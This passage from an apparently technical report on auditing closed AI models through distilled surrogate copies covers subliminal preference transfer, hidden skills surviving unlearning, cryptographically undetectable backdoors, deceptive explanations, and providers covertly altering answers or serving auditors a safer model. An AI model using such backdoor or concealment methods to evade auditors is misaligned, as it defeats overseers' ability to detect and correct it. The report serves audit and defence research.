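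In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show that neither LoRA nor a shared base model is strictly necessary for a preference to transfer. They transferred one while training all the weights of Pythia, a small model, and also between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. But the effect was far weaker between different models. When the two Pythia models were the same, 97% of text-only students ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control student, and the typical increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the share fell to 19% and the typical increase to 0.8 points.

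Tang and colleagues also found part of the signal in the text. They replaced the numbers in the students' training data with random ones that kept only the frequencies of the original model's numbers. In Pythia, this preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer, so those frequencies carried much of the preference. In OLMo, it preserved only 5% to 36%.

On this evidence, subliminal learning is of little use to an outside auditor. The auditor rarely has the closed model's base model and usually gets text without probabilities, and the effect is weakest under these conditions. It is more relevant to a developer that distils its own models. Dubiński and colleagues made a Qwen model cheat at chess and trained copies of it on number sequences, using the probabilities. The copies tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before training.

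### Fine-tuning tests for latent capabilities

An auditor who can't fine-tune the original model to test for hidden skills might fine-tune a surrogate instead. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides strong evidence that the auditor may learn little about the original from the result.

Lee and colleagues trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until almost no difference remained. They gave the same training to a network with random starting weights. All three models now behaved alike, and none appeared to know Korean. But the training had hidden the bilingual model's Korean without removing it. When the researchers fine-tuned all three on Korean text, that model recovered the language quickly,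 while the other two learned it slowly.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues suppressed the bilingual model's Korean with three standard unlearning methods. Fine-tuning the suppressed model soon brought the Korean back. They also distilled the suppressed model into a network with random starting weights. This student copied the suppressed model's behaviour, including its apparent ignorance of Korean, but relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never trained on it. The same thing happened with arithmetic when they suppressed multiplication and division.

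The students in these experiments learned from the full probabilities, which is more than an outside auditor usually gets. Even so, the latent skill remained in the suppressed model's weights and did not transfer to them. Lee and colleagues also tried students that began as damaged copies of the suppressed model, with its weights shrunk and mixed with random noise. Copies that were more heavily damaged before distillation relearned the hidden skill more slowly.

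Lee and colleagues present this as good news because developers who distil their models anyway could remove dangerous skills at little extra cost. But fine-tuning a surrogate can mislead an auditor in both directions. If the closed model has a hidden skill that the surrogate's base model lacks, fine-tuning the surrogate probably won't reveal it. If only the base model has the skill, the surrogate may learn not to show it, much as the bilingual model did, and fine-tuning will bring it back.

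In both cases the test mostly measures the surrogate's base model. An auditor can check this by fine-tuning the base model on the same data without distilling it first. If the base model and the surrogate end up with similar scores, the test provides no evidence about the closed model. If the surrogate does clearly better, and also beats a control student trained on another model's answers, then distillation transferred something useful from the closed model. The benchmark experiments suggest that this is possible, since a little of the originals' knowledge passed through unrelated text. But those originals gave the answers readily when asked. There is less reason to expect such transfer from a model that hides a skill, and finding no difference wouldn't show that the closed model lacks that skill.

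### Backdoors that no query can find

The backdoors in these experiments left traces because researchers planted them by ordinary fine-tuning. A developer could hide one more effectively. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard assumptions, a developer can give any classifier a backdoor that nobody can feasibly find by querying the classifier.

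Their construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. The developer adds a verification step to the classifier $h$ that treats one part of each input as a message $m$ and another part as its signature $\sigma$:

$$\tilde h(m,\sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{any output the developer chooses} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m, \\ h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

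To find a single input on which the backdoored model $\tilde h$ and the original $h$ differ, an auditor would have to forge a digital signature. With a typical signature scheme, this takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, or some $10^{22}$ years at a billion attempts per second. Both models therefore give the same answers, with the same probabilities, to every prompt an auditor could realistically send. Surrogates distilled from them would be identical, so even probability distillation would not reveal the backdoor.

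The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption, though nobody has proved it. The proof also assumes that the tester has a realistic amount of computing power and that the developer is acting in bad faith, so it doesn't show how often accidental failures escape notice. The theorem is about classifiers, but a similar trick should work for a closed chatbot. Its developer could use ordinary software to check each prompt for a signature before it reaches the model.

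An inspector with access to the weights might notice the verification step, which this construction does not disguise. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction, in which the developer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. This backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and it covers only simple networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights. It is an open question whether anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

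These results limit direct tests just as much as tests on a surrogate. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't depend on detection. One is to add random noise to each input, which can break a signature, but only works if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. Another is to have the developer prove that it carried out the training as specified, including how it generated the random numbers. An outside auditor can't get that proof without the developer's cooperation.

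## Whether the copy shows why the original acts as it does

When a closed model refuses a request, an auditor often wants to know why. The explanation may be the part of the prompt that led to the refusal, or the computation inside the model that produced it. A surrogate can match the original in its outputs, in which inputs drive those outputs, or in its internal computation, and a match in one doesn't guarantee a match in the others.

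Suppose every malware request in the training prompts contains the word "exploit", and no other prompt does. The original refuses because the user wants malware, while the surrogate refuses because of the word. They agree on every training prompt and differ only when a prompt has one cue without the other, such as a question about how to exploit a glitch in a video game. Wu, Lubana and colleagues use this idea in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* to define a good stand-in as a student that responds as the teacher does when someone changes one underlying attribute of the input, such as the background of a photograph.

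That definition covers inputs but not internal mechanism. Two programs can respond identically to every change in input and still work differently, as when one adds a column of numbers from the top and the other from the bottom. The difference matters to an auditor who wants to find the part of a network that produces a behaviour, or to predict what would happen if the developer disabled that part.

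### Models with few inputs

Surrogates provide the best evidence about reasons when the original takes a short list of named inputs. An auditor can then train a surrogate whose form shows what each input does. Tan and colleagues used an additive model,

$$\text{score} = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k),$$

in which $f_0$ is a constant and each of the other terms is a curve that the auditor can plot, with optional extra terms for pairs of inputs. They also trained a second model of the same form, on the same people, to predict what actually happened to them. Comparing the two shows where the score departs from the observed risk.

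In the stop-and-frisk check, the surrogate recovered the weights of 3, 1 and 1 from 126,457 police stops with 40 features. That was an easy case because the formula was a simple sum. The Chicago police's score for the risk of being involved in a shooting was a harder one. The police say the score uses eight of the 16 features in the data. The surrogate gave weight to those eight and essentially none to the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model gave weight to the unused features too, so they carried information about shootings that the score could have used.

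For COMPAS, the proprietary reoffending score, the surrogate and the outcome model agreed on the effect of prior offences but not on the effects of race, gender, or the youngest and oldest ages. The surrogate assigned more risk than the outcomes warranted to African American defendants and women, and less to white defendants and those aged 18 and 19. Some of these groups were small, and Tan and colleagues list several possible explanations for such differences without choosing between them.

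One of those explanations is that the records lacked inputs that COMPAS uses. No surrogate, however flexible, had a typical error below about 2 points on the scores' 1-to-10 scale. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

Tan and colleagues test for missing features by comparing the errors of the surrogate and the outcome model. If a missing feature affects the score and also predicts reoffending, both models should tend to make errors on the same people. The correlation between their errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the three other scores audited. The test can't detect a missing feature that affects the score but doesn't predict the outcome.

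### What missing inputs do to an explanation

A little algebra shows why missing inputs are a problem. Suppose a score is $ax + bu$, where the auditor has records of $x$ but not of $u$, and $u$ rises by $c$ on average when $x$ rises by 1. A surrogate fitted to $x$ alone will give it a weight of

$$a + bc.$$

If the score does not depend on $x$ ($a = 0$), with $b = 2$ and $c = 0.5$, the surrogate still gives $x$ a weight of 1. When $x$ determines $u$ exactly, the surrogate predicts every score perfectly, but from an input that the original never used.

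*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) makes this objection to attempts to explain COMPAS from the records that the news organisation ProPublica published. COMPAS draws on a questionnaire with 137 variables. Even after supplementing ProPublica's records, Rudin and colleagues had none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

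"The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" tried to isolate the effect of age on COMPAS scores without fitting a model to all the inputs at once. People with no criminal history before their current arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age, so the lower edge of a plot of scores against age should show the effect of age alone. COMPAS's documentation describes a straight line, but the edge was curved. The raw score fell by 0.056 per year up to about age 33, by 0.032 per year up to 50, and by 0.021 per year after that. Once the paper subtracted this curve, the scores no longer showed that COMPAS depends on race. ProPublica's analysis, which assumed a straight line, had concluded that it did.

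Tan and colleagues' surrogate allowed for a curved effect of age, so it avoids ProPublica's mistake, but it used the same incomplete records. They deliberately included race to detect bias even in a model that doesn't take race as an input. Their result on race is best read as describing how scores differ between people with similar recorded features, and it doesn't establish what COMPAS computes. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the company can verify their own reconstruction either.

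Someone who wants to hide a model's reasons can use the same substitution of one input for another. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can reproduce all of a model's predictions and still leave out the features the model uses. They also built a bail classifier that used race and gender, and a simple imitation that instead used features such as previous jail terms. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times as likely to trust the classifier when they saw the imitation as when they saw the classifier's own rules.

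### Clinical models that the auditor could query

An auditor who can query the original is much better able to learn why it acts as it does, because changing one input at a time breaks the correlations between inputs. Liu and Yang tested this on 32 models that predicted death or disability after a stroke from 25 clinical inputs. The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, which could send any inputs and had to write its surrogate as an explicit formula.

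The formulas reproduced the models closely, accounting on average for 97.6% of the variation in the predictions (mean $R^2$ = 0.976). The typical formula had 128 terms, while a surrogate that a human analyst fitted had 42 terms and an $R^2$ of 0.959. An auditor can test what a 128-term formula implies about the model, but few doctors could read it and see why a patient got a high score.

Liu and Yang planted a flaw in 24 of the models. One, for example, predicted too little risk for patients who had recently taken aspirin and had visible damage on a brain scan. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 69 of 72 runs by querying the original models throughout, so its results don't show that an auditor with only the surrogate would have found the flaws.

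A high $R^2$ doesn't show it either. The aspirin flaw lowered the log-odds by 1 for 6% of patients, which adds about $0.06 \times 0.94 = 0.056$ to the variance of the predictions. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 1.5 (a variance of 2.25), a surrogate that missed the flaw but was otherwise perfect would still have an $R^2$ of about 0.975.

Weeding out false alarms also required queries to the original, because 60% of the problem reports that could be checked failed the check Liu and Yang had set in advance. GPT-6 Astra reported more problems per run in models without a planted flaw (17.3) than in models with one (10.0). A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but the people who wrote it knew which kinds to look for.

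Access to the weights added little for models this small. Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two neural networks, and its surrogates had a mean $R^2$ of 0.951, compared with 0.947 when it could only query the networks.

### Which parts of a prompt drive the answer

A chatbot has no short list of inputs whose effects an auditor could plot. The auditor can instead remove one part of a prompt and see how the answer changes, which is called *leave-one-out attribution*. For a question with two possible answers, a convenient measure of the change is the *log-odds*,

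$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P(\text{false} \mid x).$$

This is positive when the model leans towards "true" and negative when it leans towards "false". The denominator of the softmax cancels in the subtraction, so an auditor needs only the log probabilities of the two answers. The attribution of sentence $i$ is

$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without sentence } i).$$

If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.8, the log-odds of "true" are 1.39. If removing a sentence makes "true" and "false" equally likely, the log-odds fall to 0, so the sentence has an attribution of 1.39. A sentence that pushes the model towards "false" has a negative attribution.

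Chlenski and colleagues calculated predictions and attributions for eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models on 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages. They compared the models in pairs by squared correlation, which is 1 when a straight line perfectly predicts one model's values from the other's. The median was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. When they removed single words instead of sentences, agreement on attributions fell to 0.168.

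Random variation between runs explains almost none of the shortfall, since repeat runs of the same models agreed closely enough that every pair could have scored at least 0.913. Shuffling one model's attributions among comparable parts of other prompts reduced the score to 0.175, so some of the agreement between models was real.

The gap between predictions and attributions is easy to misread, however. Much of the agreement on predictions comes from both models knowing the right answer. Imagine two models whose log-odds are centred on 3 when the answer is "true" and on −3 when it is "false", with independent random variation of standard deviation 1 around those centres. If the two answers are equally common, the correlation across all questions is

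$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 1^2} = 0.9,$$

so the squared correlation is 0.81. Yet among questions with the same answer, one model's log-odds tell us nothing about the other's. Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the correct answer held fixed:

| Questions | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
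| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer "true", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer "false", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap shrinks or disappears within each answer and reverses among questions that both models got right. Selection partly explains the last two rows, which include only log-odds of one sign and so leave less variation for the models to agree on. The results therefore don't support a general rule that models agree better on answers than on reasons. Agreement on attributions was moderate throughout, and a high score for predictions can mean little more than that both models were usually right.

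The same thing could happen in an audit of refusals. If the test prompts mix harmful and harmless requests, a surrogate that can tell the two apart will score well. The auditor should also measure agreement among the harmful requests alone, where the surrogate has to predict which ones the original refuses.

Agreement on predictions is still a good way to choose between possible surrogates. Across the 55 pairs of models, those that agreed more on predictions nearly always agreed more on attributions too (rank correlation 0.94).

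### When an open model explains a closed one

The results behind these averages vary widely between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues examined how well Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, could be used to explain the answers of GPT-4o, a closed one. They ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. The sentence that most affected Qwen's answer was also the one that most affected GPT-4o's for 82% of the questions in the top third and 47% of the rest.

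For comparison, guessing at random in the top third would have been right 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have been right 63% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict whether the two models relied on the same sentence.

An auditor can calculate this ranking from the open model alone, so it could show where a surrogate's explanations deserve more trust. But it worked much less well when the answer was "false", perhaps because such an answer often depends on something the passage leaves out. It also worked badly when a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right. They then shared a top sentence in only 40% to 49% of cases in the top third, compared with 66% to 80% when both gave the same wrong answer. Safety auditors mostly want explanations of failures, and a surrogate that doesn't fail in the same way is a poor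 source of them.

Auditors can check an explanation of this kind on the original model by deleting the sentence from the prompt and running it again. Without log probabilities, they have to estimate the change from repeated answers. If deleting a sentence lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 50%, about 20 answers to each version of the prompt give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Testing all ten sentences of a prompt this way takes 220 queries, but auditors could reduce the number by using a surrogate to choose which sentences to test first.

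### Similar internals, different functions

Looking inside the open models did not settle whether they work alike. Chlenski and colleagues compared the models' attention patterns, which describe how much a model draws on each part of the prompt as it computes its answer. The patterns were very similar across models, with a median squared correlation of 0.904, but one model's attention predicted almost none of the variation in another's attributions (0.002).

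Part of the reason is that attention is never negative, so it can't show whether a sentence pushed the model towards "true" or "false". Attention explained about 20% of the variation in the size of the effects, regardless of direction, and 14% for sentences in the passage. An auditor who found matching attention patterns would still know little about whether two models produce their answers for the same reasons.

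Removing a sentence also shifts a model's final internal state. The open models agreed fairly well on the size of the shift (0.843, or 0.599 for sentences in the passage), but poorly on how far it pointed towards one answer or the other (0.201). The signals that agreed best across models therefore required access to the internals and were the least informative about what drove the answers.

### Mechanisms in distilled copies

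Chlenski and colleagues compared independently trained models, not distilled copies. Distillation might bring a surrogate's reasons closer to the original's. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* reports that distillation can indirectly pass on properties such as which adversarial inputs fool a model. Other work suggests that only some of the original's mechanisms survive distillation.

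*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compares GPT-2, a small language model with 12 layers, to DistilGPT-2, a distilled version with six. It uses two tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 gets the answer. In one, the model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to" with the right name, here "Anna". GPT-2 preferred the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. Some DistilGPT-2 components had attention patterns that resembled those of the GPT-2 components that pick out the name, with correlations of up to 0.78, but none of them performed the same function.

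The other task was to complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. DistilGPT-2 was right 87.3% of the time and GPT-2 94.0%. The component that compares the years was in the tenth layer of GPT-2 and the fifth layer of DistilGPT-2, but its attention pattern was nearly the same in both, with an average correlation of 0.945. An auditor who studied DistilGPT-2 would therefore have learned something true about how GPT-2 compares years, but nothing about how it tracks names.

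Even when a mechanism survives distillation, the copy may depend on it more or less than the original does. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) examines how GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 continue a sequence of numbers. Disabling the component that detects numbers reduced the preference for the right answer by 33% in GPT-2 but by 88% in DistilGPT-2, which had fewer components that could take over. An auditor studying such a surrogate might conclude that disabling one component would remove a dangerous behaviour, when the behaviour would largely continue in the original.

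Haskins and Adams also propose a score for how well two models' components align on a task. It should be used with care because it averages over all matched components, so the many that matter little in either model can raise it. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.92 on the task with names, although by the study's figures DistilGPT-2 preferred the wrong name on average.

These copies had advantages that an outside auditor's surrogate would lack. DistilGPT-2 started from half of GPT-2's layers and learned from its full output probabilities. A surrogate built on another company's base model and trained on text is less likely to develop the same mechanisms. However, halving the number of layers may have destroyed some mechanisms that a larger surrogate could have kept.

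### Training a surrogate to share the original's reasons

A student trained only to match its teacher's outputs tends to learn whichever cue is easiest. Wu and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures that contained several cues to the right label, including a photograph and a box of random pixels whose position indicated the label. With ordinary distillation, students relied on the box and largely ignored the photograph when both were available, as their teachers had. Students could also learn cues their teachers had never used if those cues correlated with the teachers' answers in the distillation data.

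Two other methods often brought students closer to their teachers, but neither transferred the mechanisms perfectly. One matches the models' gradients with respect to the input, and the other matches their internal representations. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) aligns specific components of a small Llama model with those of a larger one. All three methods need access that the provider of a closed model withholds.

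However, an outside auditor could approximate the gradient method, which Wu and colleagues note is equivalent to ordinary distillation on slightly altered inputs. The auditor could send the original several edited versions of each prompt, with a sentence removed or a word replaced, and train the surrogate on all the answers. In the earlier example, a few harmless prompts containing "exploit" and a few malware requests without it would teach the surrogate which cue matters. This approximation works only for cues the auditor thinks to vary, and each edited prompt requires another query.

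*Good Teachers Explain* (2024) reports that student models trained to match their teacher's explanations as well as its outputs had explanations more like the teacher's and agreed with it more often. Approximate explanations calculated in advance were enough for this training, so an auditor might be able to train a surrogate on attributions obtained through queries.

### A test on distilled copies

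Chlenski and colleagues' method could show whether distillation makes a surrogate's reasons more like the original's. Researchers would use an open model as the original, so that they could measure its attributions precisely and look inside it. To make the surrogate, they would train a different developer's base model on the original's text alone, as an outside auditor would have to. They would then measure how well the surrogate's attributions agree with the original's on new prompts of the kind the audit uses, separating prompts the original refuses from those it answers.

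That figure means little without comparisons. The base model's score before distillation shows how much agreement already existed. A control student trained on another model's answers shows how much agreement comes from distillation in general. Agreement between repeat runs of the original model sets the highest score that a surrogate could reach. In Chlenski and colleagues' data, open models not distilled from the closed ones had a median agreement of 0.404 with them on attributions, so a distilled surrogate would need to do clearly better to justify its training queries.

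To test mechanisms, the researchers would identify the components behind a behaviour in the surrogate, predict how disabling the matching components in the original would affect it, and then disable them. An outside auditor can repeat the attribution test on a closed model by sampling answers to edited prompts, but can't disable its components. Any claim about the closed model's mechanism would therefore depend on the assumption that its surrogate resembles it as closely as the open models' surrogates resembled them.

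## Which system was copied, and whether auditors may copy it

An outside auditor always queries the provider's whole system, not just the closed model that this report has so far called "the original." The provider may add hidden instructions to a prompt, run it through a filter, or choose which of several models will answer it. Another filter may check the answer before the auditor receives it. A surrogate trained on these answers copies the whole system into one set of weights.

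### When a filter's refusals look like the model's

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 malware requests. A separate filter blocks 900 of them and returns a polite refusal, and the model complies with 60 of the other 100. The auditor observes a 6% compliance rate, and a faithful surrogate will comply at about the same rate. That rate is correct for the filter and model together. But if the blocked requests were similar to the rest, the model alone would comply with 60%, and a business that licensed it without the filter would have a far more dangerous product than the audit suggested.

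The mistake matters even more when the auditor looks inside the surrogate. Because the surrogate has no separate filter, its own weights have to produce the refusals. The auditor may find the components responsible, but the closed model may contain nothing like them.

Some interfaces mark blocked requests with a special code, so the auditor can leave them out of the training data. The surrogate then copies the model and not the filter. However, it is trained only on prompts that the filter let through, so its answers to the 900 blocked prompts are extrapolated from the model's answers to the rest.

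Hidden instructions can also change a system's behaviour while the model stays the same. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) added hidden jailbreaking instructions to two open models. The outputs changed so much that 100 answers were usually enough to detect the change.

When a system routes requests among several models, the surrogate may not resemble any of them. If 80% of malware requests go to a model that complies with 2% of them and 20% go to one that complies with 12%, the surrogate learns a rate of 4%, which neither model has. Outputs alone therefore usually support only a claim about the system, and an auditor should state whether a claim is about the system or the model.

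### How a surrogate goes out of date

A surrogate goes out of date when the provider changes any part of the system, and even an update made for unrelated reasons can affect safety. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on five groups of ordinary language tasks. One of the resulting models produced more toxic text than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

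Providers also change how they run a model, for example by quantizing it (storing its weights at lower precision) to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) examined nine companies that served open Llama models in 2024 and found that only two disclosed optimizations that could alter the outputs.

The model being copied can also change during data collection. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how MiniMax, a Chinese developer, was distilling Claude when Anthropic released a new version, and redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If a provider doesn't announce a change, an auditor may not notice it and will then train a surrogate on a mixture of two versions.

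### Three tests for a changed model

Statisticians can test for such changes using only outputs. The tests differ in what they compare and how well they suit a closed model.

*Model equality testing*, the method of Gao and colleagues, asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. For a closed model, one set can be answers that the auditor stored earlier. The test measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same character. It then calculates

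$$D = \bar k_{\text{old,old}} + \bar k_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar k_{\text{old,new}},$$

where each $\bar k$ is an average similarity between pairs of answers. If two old answers match at 30% of positions on average, two new ones also at 30%, and an old and a new one at only 25%, then $D$ is 0.10. To find out whether chance could explain this, the auditor shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculates $D$ each time.

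The test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantization or a hidden watermark, using ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%. That figure comes from comparing tokens, but closed models usually return plain text, which makes the test weaker. On text from one Llama model, it always detected replacement by a model from another family. It detected a watermark only 32% of the time and 8-bit quantization only 7% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, for less than a dollar each, the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published.

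The *rank-based uniformity test* of Zhu and colleagues needs only one answer per prompt from the provider, but it also needs an authentic copy of the model on the auditor's own computer. For each of 100 prompts, the copy writes 100 answers. The auditor scores every answer by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens its words tend to be, and finds where the provider's answer ranks among the 100, as a fraction $r$ between 0 and 1. If the provider is serving the same model, these fractions should be spread evenly. With the $n$ fractions sorted from smallest to largest, the test statistic is

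$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - \frac{i - 1/2}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n},$$

which grows as they depart from even spacing.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the rank test's detection rate over every possible share of traffic sent to an altered model. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 for hidden jailbreaking instructions, 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit quantization, and at most 0.13 for 8-bit quantization. Model equality testing scored lower on most of these changes.

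An auditor of a closed model has no authentic copy. Using a surrogate instead would raise an alarm immediately, because no surrogate matches the model perfectly. But the auditor could rank both stored and new answers against the surrogate's answers and test whether the two sets of ranks differ. Zhu and colleagues did not try this version, so its detection rate is unknown.

*Behavioural shift auditing*, developed by Richter and colleagues, looks for a change in one behaviour, such as toxicity. A grader scores an old and a new answer to each prompt from 0 to 1, and a small neural network bets on how the scores will differ. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and after each prompt it becomes

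$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$

Here $b_t$ and $b'_t$ are the scores of the old and new answers, $\phi$ is the network trained on earlier prompts, and $\epsilon$ is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. If $\epsilon$ is zero and nothing has changed, $\phi(b_t)$ and $\phi(b'_t)$ have the same average, so the bettor can't expect to gain. The chance that the bettor's wealth *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the auditor can check after every prompt and stop as soon as it reaches 20. If a real change lets the bettor gain a steady 3% per prompt, reaching 20 takes about 100 prompts.

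Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models by fine-tuning and saved ten versions of each along the way. For Llama, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and more altered ones with fewer prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

| Test | Answers needed from the closed model | False alarms | Main weakness for this use |
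|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 250 stored and 250 per check | 5% per check | Reacts to harmless changes in format |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 100 per check | 5% per check | Needs an authentic local copy |
| Behavioural shift auditing | Hundreds to 2,000, with stored answers to the same prompts | At most 5% over the whole run | Tests only the behaviour that the grader scores |

### Deciding that a surrogate has expired

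An auditor should prepare for these tests while collecting the training answers, because the old version may not be available later. The auditor should store repeated answers to a fixed set of ordinary prompts, and graded answers to several hundred prompts of the kind the audit uses.

Model equality testing is cheap enough to run every week on the ordinary prompts. But 52 independent tests at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce at least one false alarm in 93% of years. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per test reduces this to about 5% of years, but the test will miss more real changes.

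The equality test may correctly detect a difference that is trivial. Zhu and colleagues found one service whose answers failed the test every time, apparently because it dropped the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%. The auditor should look for causes like this first, then run the behavioural test on the audit prompts, with $\epsilon$ set to the largest change that would leave the audit claim valid.

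Whether the surrogate is still usable after the model is updated depends on the claim. If the model's outputs have changed but its failure rate on malware requests has not, the old failure rate may still be usable. If the rate has changed, the auditor can use new paired prompts to correct the surrogate's result for the new version without retraining. A claim about why the model refuses is more fragile, because an update can change the reasons without changing the refusal rate. If the reasons have changed, the auditor needs a new surrogate.

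The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence. Richter and colleagues warn that their test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, and 250 ordinary answers would be very unlikely to expose one either.

### When the provider treats auditors differently

All these tests rely on the auditor getting the same answers as everyone else. Suppose a provider recognises the auditor's account and serves it a cautious model that complies with 1% of malware requests, while other customers get one that complies with 10%. The surrogate will comply with about 1%. It will pass validation, because the validation answers come from the cautious model too, and the weekly tests will show no change. The auditor would collect the same data if the other customers' model complied with 50%, so no analysis of that data can reveal the difference.

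Direct tests have the same weakness, but training a surrogate makes special treatment more likely. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which recommends that providers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. According to *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026), the agencies want providers to do this without telling the user. Anthropic is also developing safeguards intended to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without affecting legitimate customers.

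An honest auditor could easily trigger such a defence. Anthropic lists the signs of a distillation attack as a large volume of prompts, concentrated in a few areas, with repetitive structures. A set of 25,000 malware requests fits that description well. If the provider altered some of the answers, the surrogate would learn the alterations. The answers to the paired prompts might be altered too, so the usual correction could fail.

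One possible remedy is for the provider to attach a cryptographic proof to each answer, showing that a particular model produced it. Gao and colleagues point out that this requires the provider's cooperation and is far too slow for large language models. One system from 2022 took 41 minutes to produce a proof for a single prediction by a small image classifier. For now, an auditor needs someone with access to the provider's servers to confirm which model is running.

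### The rules on copying

Auditors also need permission to make a surrogate. In 2025, the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models. An auditor could argue that a surrogate made only for testing doesn't compete, but the provider can close the account before the dispute is settled. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, warn that people who break or circumvent its rules and safeguards may lose access. A safety audit may involve deliberately trying to get past those safeguards.

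In February, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the leading US developers, set out the industry's view in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The brief describes authorised distillation as distillation within a company or of an open model with a permissive licence. It says adversarial distillation often involves covert access and malicious actors breaching the developer's terms. An auditor who openly copies a closed model fits neither description. The Forum acknowledges that every method it lists, including the discriminator training that Chi and colleagues used, also has benign uses. It hopes to avoid impeding legitimate research but offers no exemption for it.

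The September advisory likewise calls distillation a legitimate research technique. It makes recommendations to companies but does not outlaw copying, and it targets six Chinese developers. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses the US government of inconsistency because the Justice Department had argued eight days earlier that training on copyrighted writing is fair use. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation can be theft if nobody can hold copyright in AI outputs. Even if it isn't theft, a provider can still enforce its contract, so winning the copyright argument wouldn't give an auditor access.

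The providers' main safety argument is that distillation can copy a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. The medical surrogate that lost the original model's refusals supports this argument. The providers also cite the scale of the abuse. Anthropic attributes more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. It has tightened its checks on education and security research accounts because distillers often exploited those accounts.

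Auditors can reply that they would use their own names, keep the surrogate secure and never release it. But they can't simply say they would copy much less, because Anthropic attributes just over 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek, fewer than the 200,000 answers that Chi and colleagues used to train their surrogates. A better reply is that a company shouldn't decide what outsiders may check. In September, the advocacy group ARI and other organisations wrote to the US Senate, objecting that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" (ARI, 2026).

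Some researchers have called for a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to sue good-faith safety testers or close their accounts. To cover surrogates, it would also have to permit auditors to train on the model's outputs and guarantee that the company doesn't alter those outputs. It could require auditors to register, limit their queries, protect the surrogate's weights and delete them after the audit.

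Such an exemption seems reasonable, but it might not achieve much. A provider willing to grant it could instead run the auditor's tests on the original, which would give better evidence and create no copy to protect. A law could force an unwilling provider to grant the exemption, but that provider would also have the strongest motive to alter its answers.

### What deeper access would add

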